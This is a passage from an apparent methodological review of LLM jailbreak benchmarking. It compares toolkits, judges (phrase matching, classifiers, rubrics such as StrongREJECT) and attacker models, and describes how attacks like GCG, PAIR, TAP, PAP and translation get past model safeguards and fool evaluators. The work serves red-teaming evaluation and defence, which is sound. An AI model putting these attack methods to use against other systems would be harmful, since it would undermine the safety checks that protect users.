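JailbreakBench, by contrast, places no limits on an attack's settings. Chao and colleagues wanted to test defences as well as models, and the best attack on a defence is usually one adapted to it. When they sent saved prompts to defended models, a filter that blocks improbable text cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 80% to 3% and left PAIR's at 69%. The 3% is a lower bound on GCG's potential success rate, since nobody had redesigned the attack to get past the filter.

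This freedom means that budgets differ, and counting queries only partly makes up for it. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 69% of requests with an average of 34 queries. An attack that combines a handwritten template with a random search for a suffix succeeded on 89% with an average of two. That average leaves out the work of perfecting the template and finding a good starting suffix, whereas PAIR starts from nothing on each request. The second attack clearly takes little effort to run once someone has prepared it, but we can't tell from the query counts which attack took less effort overall.

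*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), later renamed JailbreakRadar, is a single large comparison rather than a general toolkit. It covers 17 attacks, eight targets and 160 questions, ten for each of 16 kinds of policy violation. GPT-4 judges each response on three points, and a response counts as a success only if all three are positive. GPT-4's verdicts matched human labels on 94.8% of 640 responses.

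Chu and colleagues had to adopt one definition of a "step" before they could give all the attacks the same budget, because the attacks count steps differently. In GCG, a step is a round of optimisation, while in TAP it is a query to the target. TAP also queries a model that predicts which prompts are likely to work, but its step count omits those queries.

The number of responses could not be the same for every attack. Most attacks got one response per prompt, but one works by changing the target's sampling settings. That attack got 50 responses per question and counted as successful on a question if any of the 50 succeeded.

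The random-search attack that led JailbreakBench also came first here, with an average of 85% across the eight models. The two teams used different requests and judges, which makes their agreement more informative.

Other results agree much less well. In JailbreakRadar, Chu and colleagues report that Llama 2 7B gave successful answers to 31% of their questions with no attack. In HarmBench, the same model answered none of the plain requests. Neither test used an attack, so attacks can't explain the difference. The requests and the judges both differ, and we can't say how much each contributed. An attack that scored 31% on this model would be a notable success in HarmBench but might be no better than using no attack in JailbreakRadar.

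Whether attacks should be run with common settings depends on the purpose of the comparison. A test of whether PAIR's method is better than TAP's should give both the same attacker model and judge, even if neither is at its best. But a test of how easily a model breaks should run every attack at full strength, because a real attacker would. HarmBench and JailbreakBench each lean towards one of these purposes, but readers often use either benchmark's table for both.

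### What the newer toolkits added

The toolkits of 2025 and 2026 added defences first. AISafetyLab has 13 attacks, 16 defences and seven judges, and users can apply several defences at once. Zhang and colleagues tested every attack against every defence on Vicuna-7B. AutoDAN succeeded on 92% of requests with no defence, 90% with a filter that blocks improbable text and 0% with Prompt Guard, a classifier that screens prompts. The toolkit also measures how often each defence makes the model refuse harmless requests, because a defence could stop every attack by refusing every request.

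AISafetyLab's test used 50 requests. If each request received one verdict, every success rate would be a multiple of 2%, but the Cipher attack's rate is 33.8%. Some rates must therefore have a different denominator, which for Cipher may be the number of individual responses. Zhang and colleagues warn that their evaluation sometimes leads to inconsistent and possibly unfair comparisons.

TeleAI-Safety has 19 attacks, 29 defences and 19 judges. Its 342 requests come from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and two other sets, and Chen and colleagues included only requests that well-aligned models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 consistently refused. This is a sensible way to address the problem with Mistral and Llama 2 above, because a success is then more likely to be due to the attack, though a weaker target may still answer some of the requests without one.

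Having more judges doesn't settle which one to use. The main success rates for Vicuna-7B in TeleAI-Safety match the average over all 19 judges. PAIR's average success rate is 74%, but its rate is 2% under ShieldGemma, one of the judges, which also detects almost no successes for most other attacks. The average doesn't correspond to any single definition of success, and it would change if Chen and colleagues added or dropped a judge.

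OpenRT, from January 2026, includes 37 attacks. Nine of them use images and don't need access to the target's internals, for instance by putting the request into a picture of text. Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their results cover 35 of the attacks and leave out the two that need the target's gradients.

OpenRT fixes more about the attack than the other toolkits do. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the text prompts for every attack that needed an attacker model, and GPT-4o-mini scored the replies from 1 to 5. Only a 5, for full compliance, counted as a success, so a reply that contained clearly forbidden content but did not fully comply would fail with a 4. HarmBench counts a clear attempt as a success, so the two frameworks can give different success rates for the same replies to the same requests.

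OpenRT reports token use alongside success rate, which shows that budgets remained very unequal. Against GPT-5.2, GPTFUZZER used 9.44 million tokens and succeeded on 11.0% of requests, while ICA used fewer than 200,000 and succeeded on 14.0%. X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan a conversation together, used between 1.6 and 3.3 million tokens and succeeded on 75.5%. A small budget therefore doesn't explain GPTFUZZER's low success rate, at least on this target.

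### What remains with the user

A user of these toolkits still has to decide how much computation each attack gets, and often which model writes the prompts. TeleAI-Safety, the clearest case, has settings for the attacker model, the target's temperature (the amount of randomness in its replies) and the number of search rounds, but Chen and colleagues do not report which attacker model or budgets they used for their own results. The software's sample files use Vicuna-13B, a 2023 model, as the attacker, with a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 512 tokens. As with EasyJailbreak's usage examples, there is no evidence that these values were used to produce the published rates.

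Users also need to check whether an attack ran properly. If an attack crashes during a request, OpenRT logs the error and records a failed attack, so a bug or an interrupted connection makes the target look safer. AutoDAN-Turbo, for example, succeeded on 83.5% of requests against Mistral Large 3 but on 1% or less against 11 of the other 19 models. One of these was Llama 4 Scout, which answered 94.5% of the requests when DeepInception wrapped them in a story. The 11 models may have resisted AutoDAN-Turbo, but an attack that often failed to run would produce the same figures, and users can distinguish the two only by checking the logs.

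Two frameworks also report strong results for attacks that their own developers helped write. In OpenRT, the winning attack, EvoSynth, succeeded on every request for 18 of the 20 models, and seven of its eight creators also worked on OpenRT. TeleAI-Safety's own attack, Morpheus, averaged 69% on the nine closed models, compared with 45% for the next best attack, but several attacks matched or beat it on the open models.

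A team may include its own new attack simply because the attack is strong. But the team also knows that attack best, as CodeChameleon's creators did in EasyJailbreak, and shared software doesn't remove this advantage.

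## How the judge changes the result

Each of the six frameworks compared above uses a different final judge. Changing the judge can move the success rate for the same attack and target from one end of the scale to the other.

### Three kinds of judge

*JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviews about 90 jailbreak papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and presents a toolkit that runs many of the papers' judges on the same responses. Some papers had people label responses. The automated judges were lists of refusal phrases, trained classifiers, or language models following written instructions.

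Phrase matching counts a response as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It takes very little compute and always gives the same verdict for the same response and list, but research groups wrote their own lists, so the verdict can depend on which one is used. The GCG paper's list has no entry for "unethical", so a refusal that says only "that would be unethical" counts as a jailbreak under that list but not under AutoDAN's. Several lists include "Hello!", so a fully compliant answer containing that greeting counts as a refusal.

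Ran and colleagues tested 21 judges on 50 responses from a GCG attack on Vicuna-13B. Humans had labeled 31 of the responses as successes. The judges' accuracy ranged from 38% to 90%. The least accurate was a phrase list that classified all 50 responses as refusals, probably because it includes "Sure, here is a", and GCG searches for suffixes that make the target begin its response in roughly that way. The scores of the GCG paper's own phrase list imply that it counted all 31 successes and 18 of the 19 failures as successes.

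A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, so what it counts as a success depends on how those examples were labelled. HarmBench's classifier checks whether a response is an instance of the behaviour described in the request. Content moderation services check for harmful language regardless of the request, and can miss a harmful answer written in neutral prose. On the same 50 responses, OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of the failed attacks but only 29% of the successful ones.

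A language model can read the request, the response and a set of instructions, called a rubric, and then give a verdict or a score. Rubrics vary as much as phrase lists do. With one rubric in the review by Ran and colleagues, the judge decides only whether the text answers the question or refuses it, while with PAIR's it also considers clarity, detail and accuracy. By 2024, closed models such as GPT-4 had become the most common judges in the reviewed papers.

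Phrase matching counted the cheerful plot summary from the bookseller's chatbot as a successful jailbreak, although it named nobody. If the chatbot had instead replied, "I'm sorry to spoil it, but it was the gardener," phrase matching would have recorded a refusal because of the words "I'm sorry." A judge with a sensible rubric would count only the second reply as a jailbreak.

### The StrongREJECT score

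One of the best-known rubrics grew out of doubts about a published result. An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from simply translating requests into Scots Gaelic. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce this and got mostly vacuous or incoherent replies. Their rubric therefore scores how useful a response is as well as whether the target refused:

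score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the response is. Rescaling each rating to run from 0 to 1 gives (s − 1)/4 and (c − 1)/4, and their average is (s + c − 2)/8. A refusal scores 0 whatever its other qualities, and a response with ratings of 4 and 3 scores 0.625.

The judge is also instructed to treat a response with no specific help as a refusal and to overlook most disclaimers. Neither rating measures whether the answer is true, so a confident, detailed answer could score close to 1 even if it is false.

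Souly and colleagues checked the StrongREJECT rubric against human ratings of 1,361 responses from 17 jailbreaks and four models. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching gave scores that were on average 0.48 higher than the human ratings. The average difference was 0.15 for PAIR's judge and 0.01 for the StrongREJECT rubric, both also higher than the human ratings.

They also compared how each judge ranked the jailbreaks with how people ranked them. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 the reverse order. The rubric reached 0.85 and HarmBench's classifier 0.82, but phrase matching got −0.39, so it tended to rank less effective jailbreaks higher.

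Souly and colleagues' explanation is that prompts that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable. The same attack can therefore remove the refusal and make the answer worse, but phrase matching detects only the missing refusal.

### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters in a benchmark. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3 8B using the same 50 AdvBench requests, which gives 150 combinations of request and target for each attack. They scored the results in three ways: by phrase matching, with a trained classifier from the Huang paper on sampling configurations, and with Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT rubric, where a score above 0.5 counted as a success.

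The table gives each attack's average over the three targets.

| Attack | Phrase matching | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| ICA | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
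| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranks first under phrase matching and the classifier but last under the rubric. PAP ranks seventh under phrase matching and first under the rubric. The rank correlation between phrase matching and the rubric is about −0.46, close to what Souly and colleagues found between phrase matching and human judgments.

Vicuna's responses explain much of the translation result. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of its final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The equivalent for the bookseller's chatbot would be replying "Name the murderer" when someone asked it in Zulu to name the murderer. Such a reply contains no refusal phrase and no answer.

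The classifier did not filter out these echoes either. It passed 40 of Vicuna's 50 translation responses. These appear to be the same 50 that the researchers read, and if so, at least 21 of the 31 echoes counted as successes. The classifier may have reacted to the harmful wording of the request, which an echo repeats.

The classifier counted none of the 150 DeepInception responses as successes, while the rubric counted 56, so the classifier isn't always more lenient than the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues offer several possible reasons for such disagreements, including different definitions of success, trouble with stories and the way a response is selected when there are several. Selection can't explain this one because DeepInception produced only one response per request.

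The classifier was trained on pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, so it may classify a story with nested layers as harmless. The rubric may instead rate fiction too highly when it contains nothing usable. Without human labels for these responses, we can't tell which judge is more accurate.

Phrase matching can also be too strict. ICA produced one response per request. On Vicuna, it succeeded on 20 requests by phrase matching and 22 by the rubric, so at least two responses satisfied the rubric despite containing a phrase from the refusal list.

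The rubric column is not a reference standard. Souly and colleagues ran their rubric with GPT-4o-mini rather than Qwen3-30B, and nobody has properly checked Qwen3-30B's verdicts against human labels. The closest check is a side experiment on repeated requests, where an informal reading of the responses gave a success rate of about 42% and the rubric gave 50%.

PAP's result on Vicuna deserves particular caution. It succeeded on all 50 requests with an average score of exactly 1, which means the best response to every request got top marks for both specificity and persuasiveness. Qwen3-30B both wrote the persuasive prompts and graded the responses, and the rubric score for each request was the highest of five. The classifier counted nine of the 50 as successes.

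The study covers only three small models and 50 requests, with one run of each experiment and different budgets for different attacks. It also isn't fully clear whether all three judges received the same candidate responses. These limitations make the rubric column unreliable as a ranking of the attacks, but they matter much less for the main finding, because a gap between 96.0% and 2.7% is far too large to come from chance.

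### From a judge's errors to a success rate

A judge can miss a successful attack or count a failed one as a success. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. Zhou and colleagues estimated both rates for five judges on 400 human-labeled responses when they chose a final judge for EasyJailbreak.

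| Judge | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 66.8% | 74.0% | 40.2% | 1 second |
| GPTFUZZER's classifier | 90.5% | 84.5% | 3.9% | 15 seconds |
| Llama Guard 7B | 79.8% | 64.3% | 5.4% | 3.5 minutes |
| ChatGPT | 85.5% | 85.7% | 14.7% | 3 minutes |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.5% | 94.4% | 7.4% | 12 minutes |

The percentages fit a sample of 196 successes and 204 failures. Most attacks have a lower success rate, and a judge's accuracy on an even sample is a poor guide to the success rate it will produce when successes are rare.

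Suppose the real success rate is a. Out of n responses, a × n are successes, and the judge passes a share TPR of them. The other (1 − a) × n are failures, and it passes a share FPR of those. Adding the two groups and dividing by n gives

measured rate = a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR

If an attack's real success rate is 20%, every 100 responses contain 20 successes and 80 failures. Phrase matching counts about 15 of the successes and 32 of the failures as successful, so it reports a rate of 47%, and about two thirds of its reported successes are false. GPT-4-turbo, the most accurate judge in the test, counts 19 of the successes and 6 of the failures as successful, so it reports 25%, and roughly one in four of its reported successes is false.

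GPTFUZZER's classifier reports a success rate of almost exactly 20%, which matches the real rate only because its errors cancel out. It misses about three successes and counts about three failures as successes. If the real rate were 60%, these errors would no longer cancel out, and the classifier would report 52%. A judge can therefore match the human success rate on one set of responses and still be unreliable on the next.

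The formula also shows that phrase matching narrows the range of scores. An attack that never works would still score 40.2%, and one that always works would score 74.0%, so a real difference of 10 percentage points between two attacks would appear as 3.4 points.

In principle, anyone who knows the two error rates can undo the distortion:

a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For phrase matching, correcting a measured rate of 47% recovers the 20%. But if the false positive rate on these responses were 35% instead of 40.2%, the same calculation would give 31%. The correction is fragile for a weak judge because the denominator is small, and it depends on error rates measured on other responses.

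### Why error rates can reverse a ranking

A judge's mistakes can change how attacks rank, because attacks fail in different ways and some failures are much easier to mistake for successes. If the judge had the same TPR and FPR for every attack, with the TPR higher than the FPR, its mistakes would distort the success rates but leave the attacks in the right order.

Take two imaginary attacks and a judge that passes 94% of real successes from both. Attack A really succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise gets plain refusals, of which the judge passes 5%. Attack B succeeds 10% of the time, but many of its failures are echoes of the request, and the judge passes 40% of them. The measured rates are

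A: 0.30 × 0.94 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 32%

B: 0.10 × 0.94 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 45%

A is three times as effective, but B would lead the table by 13 points.

Real judges' error rates do vary this much between sets of responses. GPTFUZZER's classifier had a false positive rate of 3.9% in EasyJailbreak's test, but its scores in *JailbreakEval* imply that it counted 7 of 19 failed attacks as successes, or 37%. With only 19 failures, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 62%, but even 16% is well above 3.9%.

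Llama Guard varied in the opposite direction. It missed most of the successes in JailbreakBench's test of judges, but only two of the 31 successes among the 50 GCG responses, which also came from JailbreakBench's archive. On those 50 responses, it was the most accurate judge that Ran and colleagues tried.

Ran, Liu and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Poster*, a short conference update, with 5,000 labelled responses from two larger collections. On the first collection, a classifier called Beaver Dam was the most accurate judge at 89%, while a prompted GPT model scored 79%. On the second, the GPT model was the most accurate at 90%, and Beaver Dam scored 82%. Several of Beaver Dam's creators had also helped create the first collection.

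### How picking the best response multiplies errors

So far the judge has seen one response per goal. In a best-of-K success rate it sees up to K, and one false positive is enough to count the goal as broken. If f is the false positive rate and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K failed responses is

1 − (1 − f)^K

The chance that a judge wrongly counts at least one failed response as a jailbreak follows the earlier formula for repeated attempts, with the judge's false positive rate in place of the attack's success rate. GPTFUZZER's classifier had the lowest false positive rate in EasyJailbreak's test, at 3.9%. Its chance of making at least one such error would be 55% over 20 failed responses and 97% over PAIR's 90 prompts. Two attacks that never work could therefore score 4% and 55% because one had a single try and the other had 20.

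Errors on the same goal are unlikely to be fully independent. A judge may treat all responses that echo the request alike, either mistaking them all for answers or recognising them all as echoes. If errors were perfectly dependent, the chance would stay at 3.9% even with 20 responses. The real figure is probably between that and the figure for independent errors, but a test on single responses can't show what it is.

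*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that this problem occurs in practice, using 6,642 human-labelled responses from four open-weight models. One of its five attacks, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to the spelling of a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers allowed for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

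The paper's correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of its reported successes that people accept. This is rather crude. If a judge flags several responses to the same goal, the chance that at least one is a real success is higher than the precision, and the correction doesn't account for successes that the judge missed. The paper also suggests continuing the search after the first flagged response and collecting several for each goal before calling it broken, which seems more useful.

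### Which judges agree best with people

A rubric's accuracy depends partly on the language model that applies it, which makes judges hard to compare. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (September 2026) describes a test that separates the rubric's effect from the model's by running five rubrics on the same model, an uncensored version of Qwen3.8-27B. The sixth judge, HarmBench's, kept its own classifier.

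The rubrics included those of StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar. The other two judges, JADES and JailMeter, are more elaborate. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each, and JailMeter extracts the relevant parts of the response and judges only those.

JADES matched human judgments most closely. On JailbreakQR, a set of 400 responses, its accuracy was 92.3% and its false positive rate was 5.8%. StrongREJECT was second with 89.5% accuracy, and HarmBench was third with 88.3%. On JailMeter-Eva, a set of 330 responses with no outright refusals, JADES had an accuracy of 95.2% and a false positive rate of 3.9%, and StrongREJECT and HarmBench again ranked second and third.

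JailbreakBench's rubric, which asks for a single overall verdict, did worse. Its accuracy of 85.5% on JailMeter-Eva sounds respectable, but only 73 of those 330 responses were successes, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 78%. The published figures imply that it found 55 of the 73 and passed 30 failures, which means that more than a third of its reported successes were false. (JailbreakBench itself runs this rubric on Llama 3 70B, so the result doesn't directly measure the official judge.)

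The JADES team also built JailbreakQR, and the JailMeter team built JailMeter-Eva. A team's labels and its rubric may well share assumptions about what counts as a jailbreak. JADES's lead is more credible because it also won on JailMeter-Eva. However, both sets are in English, so they provide no evidence about the responses on which judges disagreed most in the study by Nguyen and colleagues.

Defences also complicate judging because they can change what the target's replies look like. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) labelled replies themselves and compared four judges with those labels, for targets with and without defences. The table also gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when agreement is complete and 0 when it is no better than chance.

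| Judge | Accuracy, no defence | Kappa, no defence | Accuracy, with defence | Kappa, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 82.0% | 0.64 | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 with a rubric | 81.4% | 0.64 | 84.7% | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 71.4% | 0.38 | 74.7% | 0.49 |
| ShieldLM | 69.4% | 0.34 | 78.7% | 0.57 |

All four judges did better with defences in place, but this doesn't show that defences make responses easier to judge, because the defended sample was apparently less difficult. Luo and Han took 50 responses from each of ten experiments, four of which they chose because the automated labels looked questionable. The percentages for undefended targets fit a sample of 350 responses, the size expected if that group included all four of those experiments. The defended sample has the other 150 responses, apparently none of them from those four.

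HarmBench's classifier appears in more of these comparisons than any other judge, so its results give an idea of how well a judge's accuracy in one comparison carries over to others.

| Test | Responses | Accuracy of HarmBench's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's own | 600, also used to adjust the rubric it learned from | 93.2% |
| JailbreakBench's | 300, a third of them answers to harmless requests | 78.3% |
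| *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* | 400 from JailbreakQR | 88.3% |
| Luo and Han | 350 without defences | 82.0% |
| Luo and Han | 150 with defences | 90.0% |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B, pre-selected | 45% |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Plain requests to Gemma 27B, pre-selected | 58% |

The last two figures come from an unusual sample, on which random guessing would score 50%. A StrongREJECT judge had already flagged every response as harmful before people labelled it, and the researchers then balanced the sample between real successes and false alarms. This removed almost all the plain refusals, which are the easiest responses to judge and usually the most common. A judge could get 90% of ordinary responses right and still do no better than random guessing on this sample.

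The sample is still relevant because the reported success rate counts only responses that a judge has flagged. The paper also reports that judges' accuracy on these responses varied with the combination of attack and target, as the two figures for plain requests illustrate. Moving the threshold between success and failure didn't remove this variation. One judge, JailJudge, ranged from slightly worse than chance to modestly better at ranking harmful responses above harmless ones, depending on the attack.

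Using several judges at once has given disappointing results. In the update to *JailbreakEval*, a vote among five judges reached 81% and 86% on the two collections, compared with 89% and 90% for the best single judge on each. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on a defence against multi-turn attacks, reports that judges' verdicts on individual responses were only moderately correlated, even between judges of the same style.

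Agreement among judges would not show that their verdicts are correct either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes requests on which its judges were nearly unanimous, but their verdicts consistently differed from people's. Judges trained on similar data, or on each other's outputs, may well make the same mistakes.

### What human labels can settle

Human labels can show how often a judge departs from a stated definition of success on a particular set of responses, which is enough to rule out some judges. Phrase matching did badly in every comparison here that included it, and it is unsuitable as a final judge for translation attacks.

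Labelled responses can't show which definition of a successful jailbreak to use. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted partial compliance as harmful and did not require the content to be accurate, so code that would never run could still count as harmful. StrongREJECT gives more credit for specific and convincing answers. A vague but willing reply may count as a success under the first definition and a failure under the second, without either set of labellers being wrong.

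JailbreakQR labels responses as failed, partly successful or fully successful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* combines the last two labels. The six judges might rank differently if only full successes counted.

People also disagree even when they share a definition. The three annotators of JailbreakQR reached 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When a judge agrees with the labels about as well as the annotators agree with each other, some of its apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

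A judge's good validation result doesn't automatically carry over to a new language model, attack or language. Nguyen and colleagues note that the validation of StrongREJECT applies to the original model with that rubric, so their own judge, Qwen3-30B, would need separate validation. They recommend labelling responses from every attack and language in the experiment, using both a representative sample and cases where judges disagree. Labelling only the disagreements would make every judge look worse than it is and miss the errors that all the judges share.

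For a best-of-K success rate, researchers also need to label the responses that the procedure selects. A judge with a false positive rate of 3.9% on random responses may have a much higher rate of false successes among responses selected from 20 tries. Labelling perhaps a hundred selected responses per attack would help readers assess a table of these success rates more than labelling another thousand random responses.

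Even if a judge matched human labels perfectly, its scores wouldn't measure how much harm a response could do, because annotators generally read the responses without testing whether the instructions work. This hardly matters for harassment or hate speech, where the text itself is the harm. But a fluent answer to a hacking request may be of very little use to the person who asked if it fails in practice.

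### Why the in-loop judge should differ from the final judge

HarmBench and JailbreakBench keep the final judge out of the attack search so that the search can't exploit the judge's mistakes. When the same judge guides the search and scores the results, every mistake the search finds is counted as a successful attack.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose an attack never works, but GPTFUZZER's classifier has a 55% chance of wrongly passing at least one of its 20 responses to each goal. If that classifier is also the final judge, the attack scores 55%. If GPT-4-turbo rescores the selected responses instead, and its errors are independent of the classifier's, it passes 7.4% of them and the attack scores about 4%.

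Using a different final judge doesn't guarantee that its errors are independent of the in-loop judge's. HarmBench's final judge also made about half of the errors that its second classifier made. If the final judge repeated half of the in-loop judge's false successes, the useless attack above would still score about 28%.

Nguyen and colleagues used Qwen3-30B both to steer PAIR and to give the final rubric score. This didn't obviously help PAIR, which came sixth of the eight attacks under that judge. But without rescoring the saved responses, we can't say how much lower its 20.7% would be with an independent judge.

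*A Coin Flip for Safety* includes GCG-REINFORCE, a variant of GCG that uses a judge much more directly, optimising its suffix for responses that the judge scores as harmful. JailJudge, which was not used to select the sample, did slightly worse than chance at separating real successes from false ones among Llama 3.1 8B's responses to this attack.

The researchers also found that, for their attacks in general, people did not rate responses from later stages of the search as more harmful. But they labelled only flagged responses. A longer search could still produce flagged responses for more goals, and more real successes in total, without making the typical flagged response more harmful.

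The two judges should have different weaknesses. They should also use the same definition of success, because a more lenient in-loop judge can stop the attack too early.

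## How the attacker model changes the result

In many attacks, an attacker model writes the prompts and the judge scores the target's replies. Two groups can run the same attack on the same target with the same judge and get very different success rates because they chose different attacker models.

### Which attacks depend on one

PAIR, TAP, PAP, Crescendo and GPTFUZZER need an attacker model to write their prompts or templates, unlike GCG, ICA and DeepInception. AutoDAN uses a language model only to vary its starting prompts.

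*Bag of Tricks* (Xu, Liu and Liu, 2024) lists the attacker models the original papers used. PAIR and TAP used Vicuna-13B, GPTFUZZER used GPT-3.5, PAP used a specially trained GPT-3.5, and AutoDAN used GPT-4. A benchmark that copies each paper's settings therefore compares attacker models as well as attacks.

The same problem affects the eight-attack comparison by Nguyen and colleagues. Vicuna-13B revised the prompts for PAIR, while Qwen3-30B, a much newer model, wrote them for PAP. PAP led PAIR by 32 percentage points under the StrongREJECT rubric, and some of that lead may be due to Qwen3.

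In the rewriting attack, the target model rephrases the request, so the attacker model changes whenever the target does. Under the rubric, rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests against Vicuna-7B, 4% against Qwen3 8B and none against Llama 2 7B. It is unclear from these rates whether Llama 2 resisted the rewritten prompts or was bad at writing them.

### Refusals, format and feedback

An attacker model can fail in several ways, some of them unrelated to the target. The simplest is refusal. Suppose a tester asks a cautious commercial model to trick the bookseller's chatbot into naming the murderer, and the model declines to deceive anyone. The run counts as a failed attack, so the chatbot looks robust even though it never received a serious prompt.

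Formatting errors by the attacker model have the same effect. In PAIR, the attacker model has to return its prompt in a fixed structure, together with a short assessment of how the prompt improves on the last one. If the structure is wrong, the software can't extract the prompt. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, count such attempts as failures because they result from the attacker's incapability. This makes sense in a study of attackers, but those attempts are better treated as missing data when evaluating the target.

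The effect on a best-of-K rate can be large. Let v be the share of attempts in which the attacker model produces a usable prompt, and p the chance that a usable prompt succeeds. The chance of success within K independent attempts is then

1 − (1 − v × p)^K

Suppose two attacker models get 25 attempts per goal against the same target, and each usable prompt from either model succeeds with probability p = 0.1. A model that always produces a usable prompt succeeds on 93% of goals, while one that refuses or breaks the format 80% of the time succeeds on 40%.

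An attacker model also has to learn from the target's replies, but this seems to matter less in PAIR than its design suggests, and success seems to depend mostly on good opening attempts. Chao and colleagues found that a search is most likely to succeed on its first or second prompt, with diminishing returns after that, and that the attacker model gets stuck in a loop in very long searches. When they stopped asking for an assessment of each new prompt, the success rate fell only from 93% to 87%. Removing the example prompts from the attacker's instructions lowered it to 76%.

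General capability is harder to isolate, because a more capable attacker model usually also follows formats and uses feedback better.

### The early comparisons

Chao and colleagues tested three attacker models in PAIR, with Vicuna-13B as the target, 100 requests and up to 90 prompts for each.

| Attacker model | Success rate | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 78% | 20.0 |
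| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 28.6 |

GPT-3.5 was the largest of the three attacker models by the paper's figures, but it did worst. Chao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 is hindered as an attacker by having more safety training, and that open models are generally easier to keep to the required format. They did not count refusals or malformed prompts, or otherwise test either explanation.

Mixtral's lead over Vicuna as an attacker is less certain than its lead over GPT-3.5. The 93% above also comes from Mixtral attacking Vicuna-13B, apparently with the same settings, so the rate can vary by 5 points even when no one deliberately changes the setup.

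Xu and colleagues ran a similar test with four attacker models and 50 AdvBench requests. Based on their other results, the attack was apparently PAIR and the target was Llama 2 7B. They scored the responses with phrase matching and a GPT-4 judge.

| Attacker model | Phrase matching | GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 16% |
| Vicuna-13B | 16% | 8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 50% | 2% |

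Xu and colleagues conclude that stronger language models make better attackers. The GPT-4 column fits this, although 8% and 16% represent only four and eight requests. GPT-3.5 does better than Vicuna-13B here but worse in the PAIR paper, so these two experiments don't establish which is the better attacker.

Llama 2 ranks as the second-best attacker under phrase matching and the worst under the GPT-4 judge. A plausible explanation is that Llama 2, which often refuses requests, watered down the harmful requests or declined to write attacks at all. The target would then have received harmless text and answered it politely, which phrase matching counts as a jailbreak. If so, an attacker model that often refuses can raise the measured success rate when the judge is bad enough.

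### Why Vicuna-13B and Mixtral became the defaults

Most models that were good enough to write attacks in 2023 had safety training that made them refuse. PAIR's first default attacker was Vicuna-13B, which had little safety training and which anyone could download. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) then introduced TAP, which kept both Vicuna-13B and PAIR's in-loop judge, GPT-4.

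By mid-2024, Chao and colleagues had switched PAIR's attacker model to Mixtral 8x7B, which they considered the best open model of the time. Chao and colleagues also used it for PAIR's results in JailbreakBench, where they describe it as part of the default implementation. PAIR's attacker model in HarmBench was already Mixtral.

Each of these choices was sensible at the time, because keeping the previous paper's attacker model makes the comparison with that paper cleaner, and using an open model makes it repeatable. But as a result, Nguyen and colleagues were still using a model from 2023 to write PAIR's prompts in October 2026.

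### Six hundred pairs of models

The best evidence on attacker capability comes from Panfilov and colleagues, who tested more than 600 combinations of attacker and target. The attackers were 22 open models from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. The 29 targets included models from those families and closed models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers first removed the attackers' refusals, so that unwillingness to attack would not be mistaken for inability.

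The study ran PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo on the first 50 HarmBench requests, with 24 or 25 attempts per request. HarmBench's classifier scored every attempt afterwards and played no part in the search. Unless stated otherwise, the attacker model also served as the in-loop judge. For each pair of models, the main analysis uses the success rate of the best-performing attack.

Capability is measured by MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from engineering to law. An attacker's average success rate across the targets rose roughly linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. The rank correlation is reported as above 0.84 in the results section but above 0.88 in the introduction, so the lower figure is safer to use.

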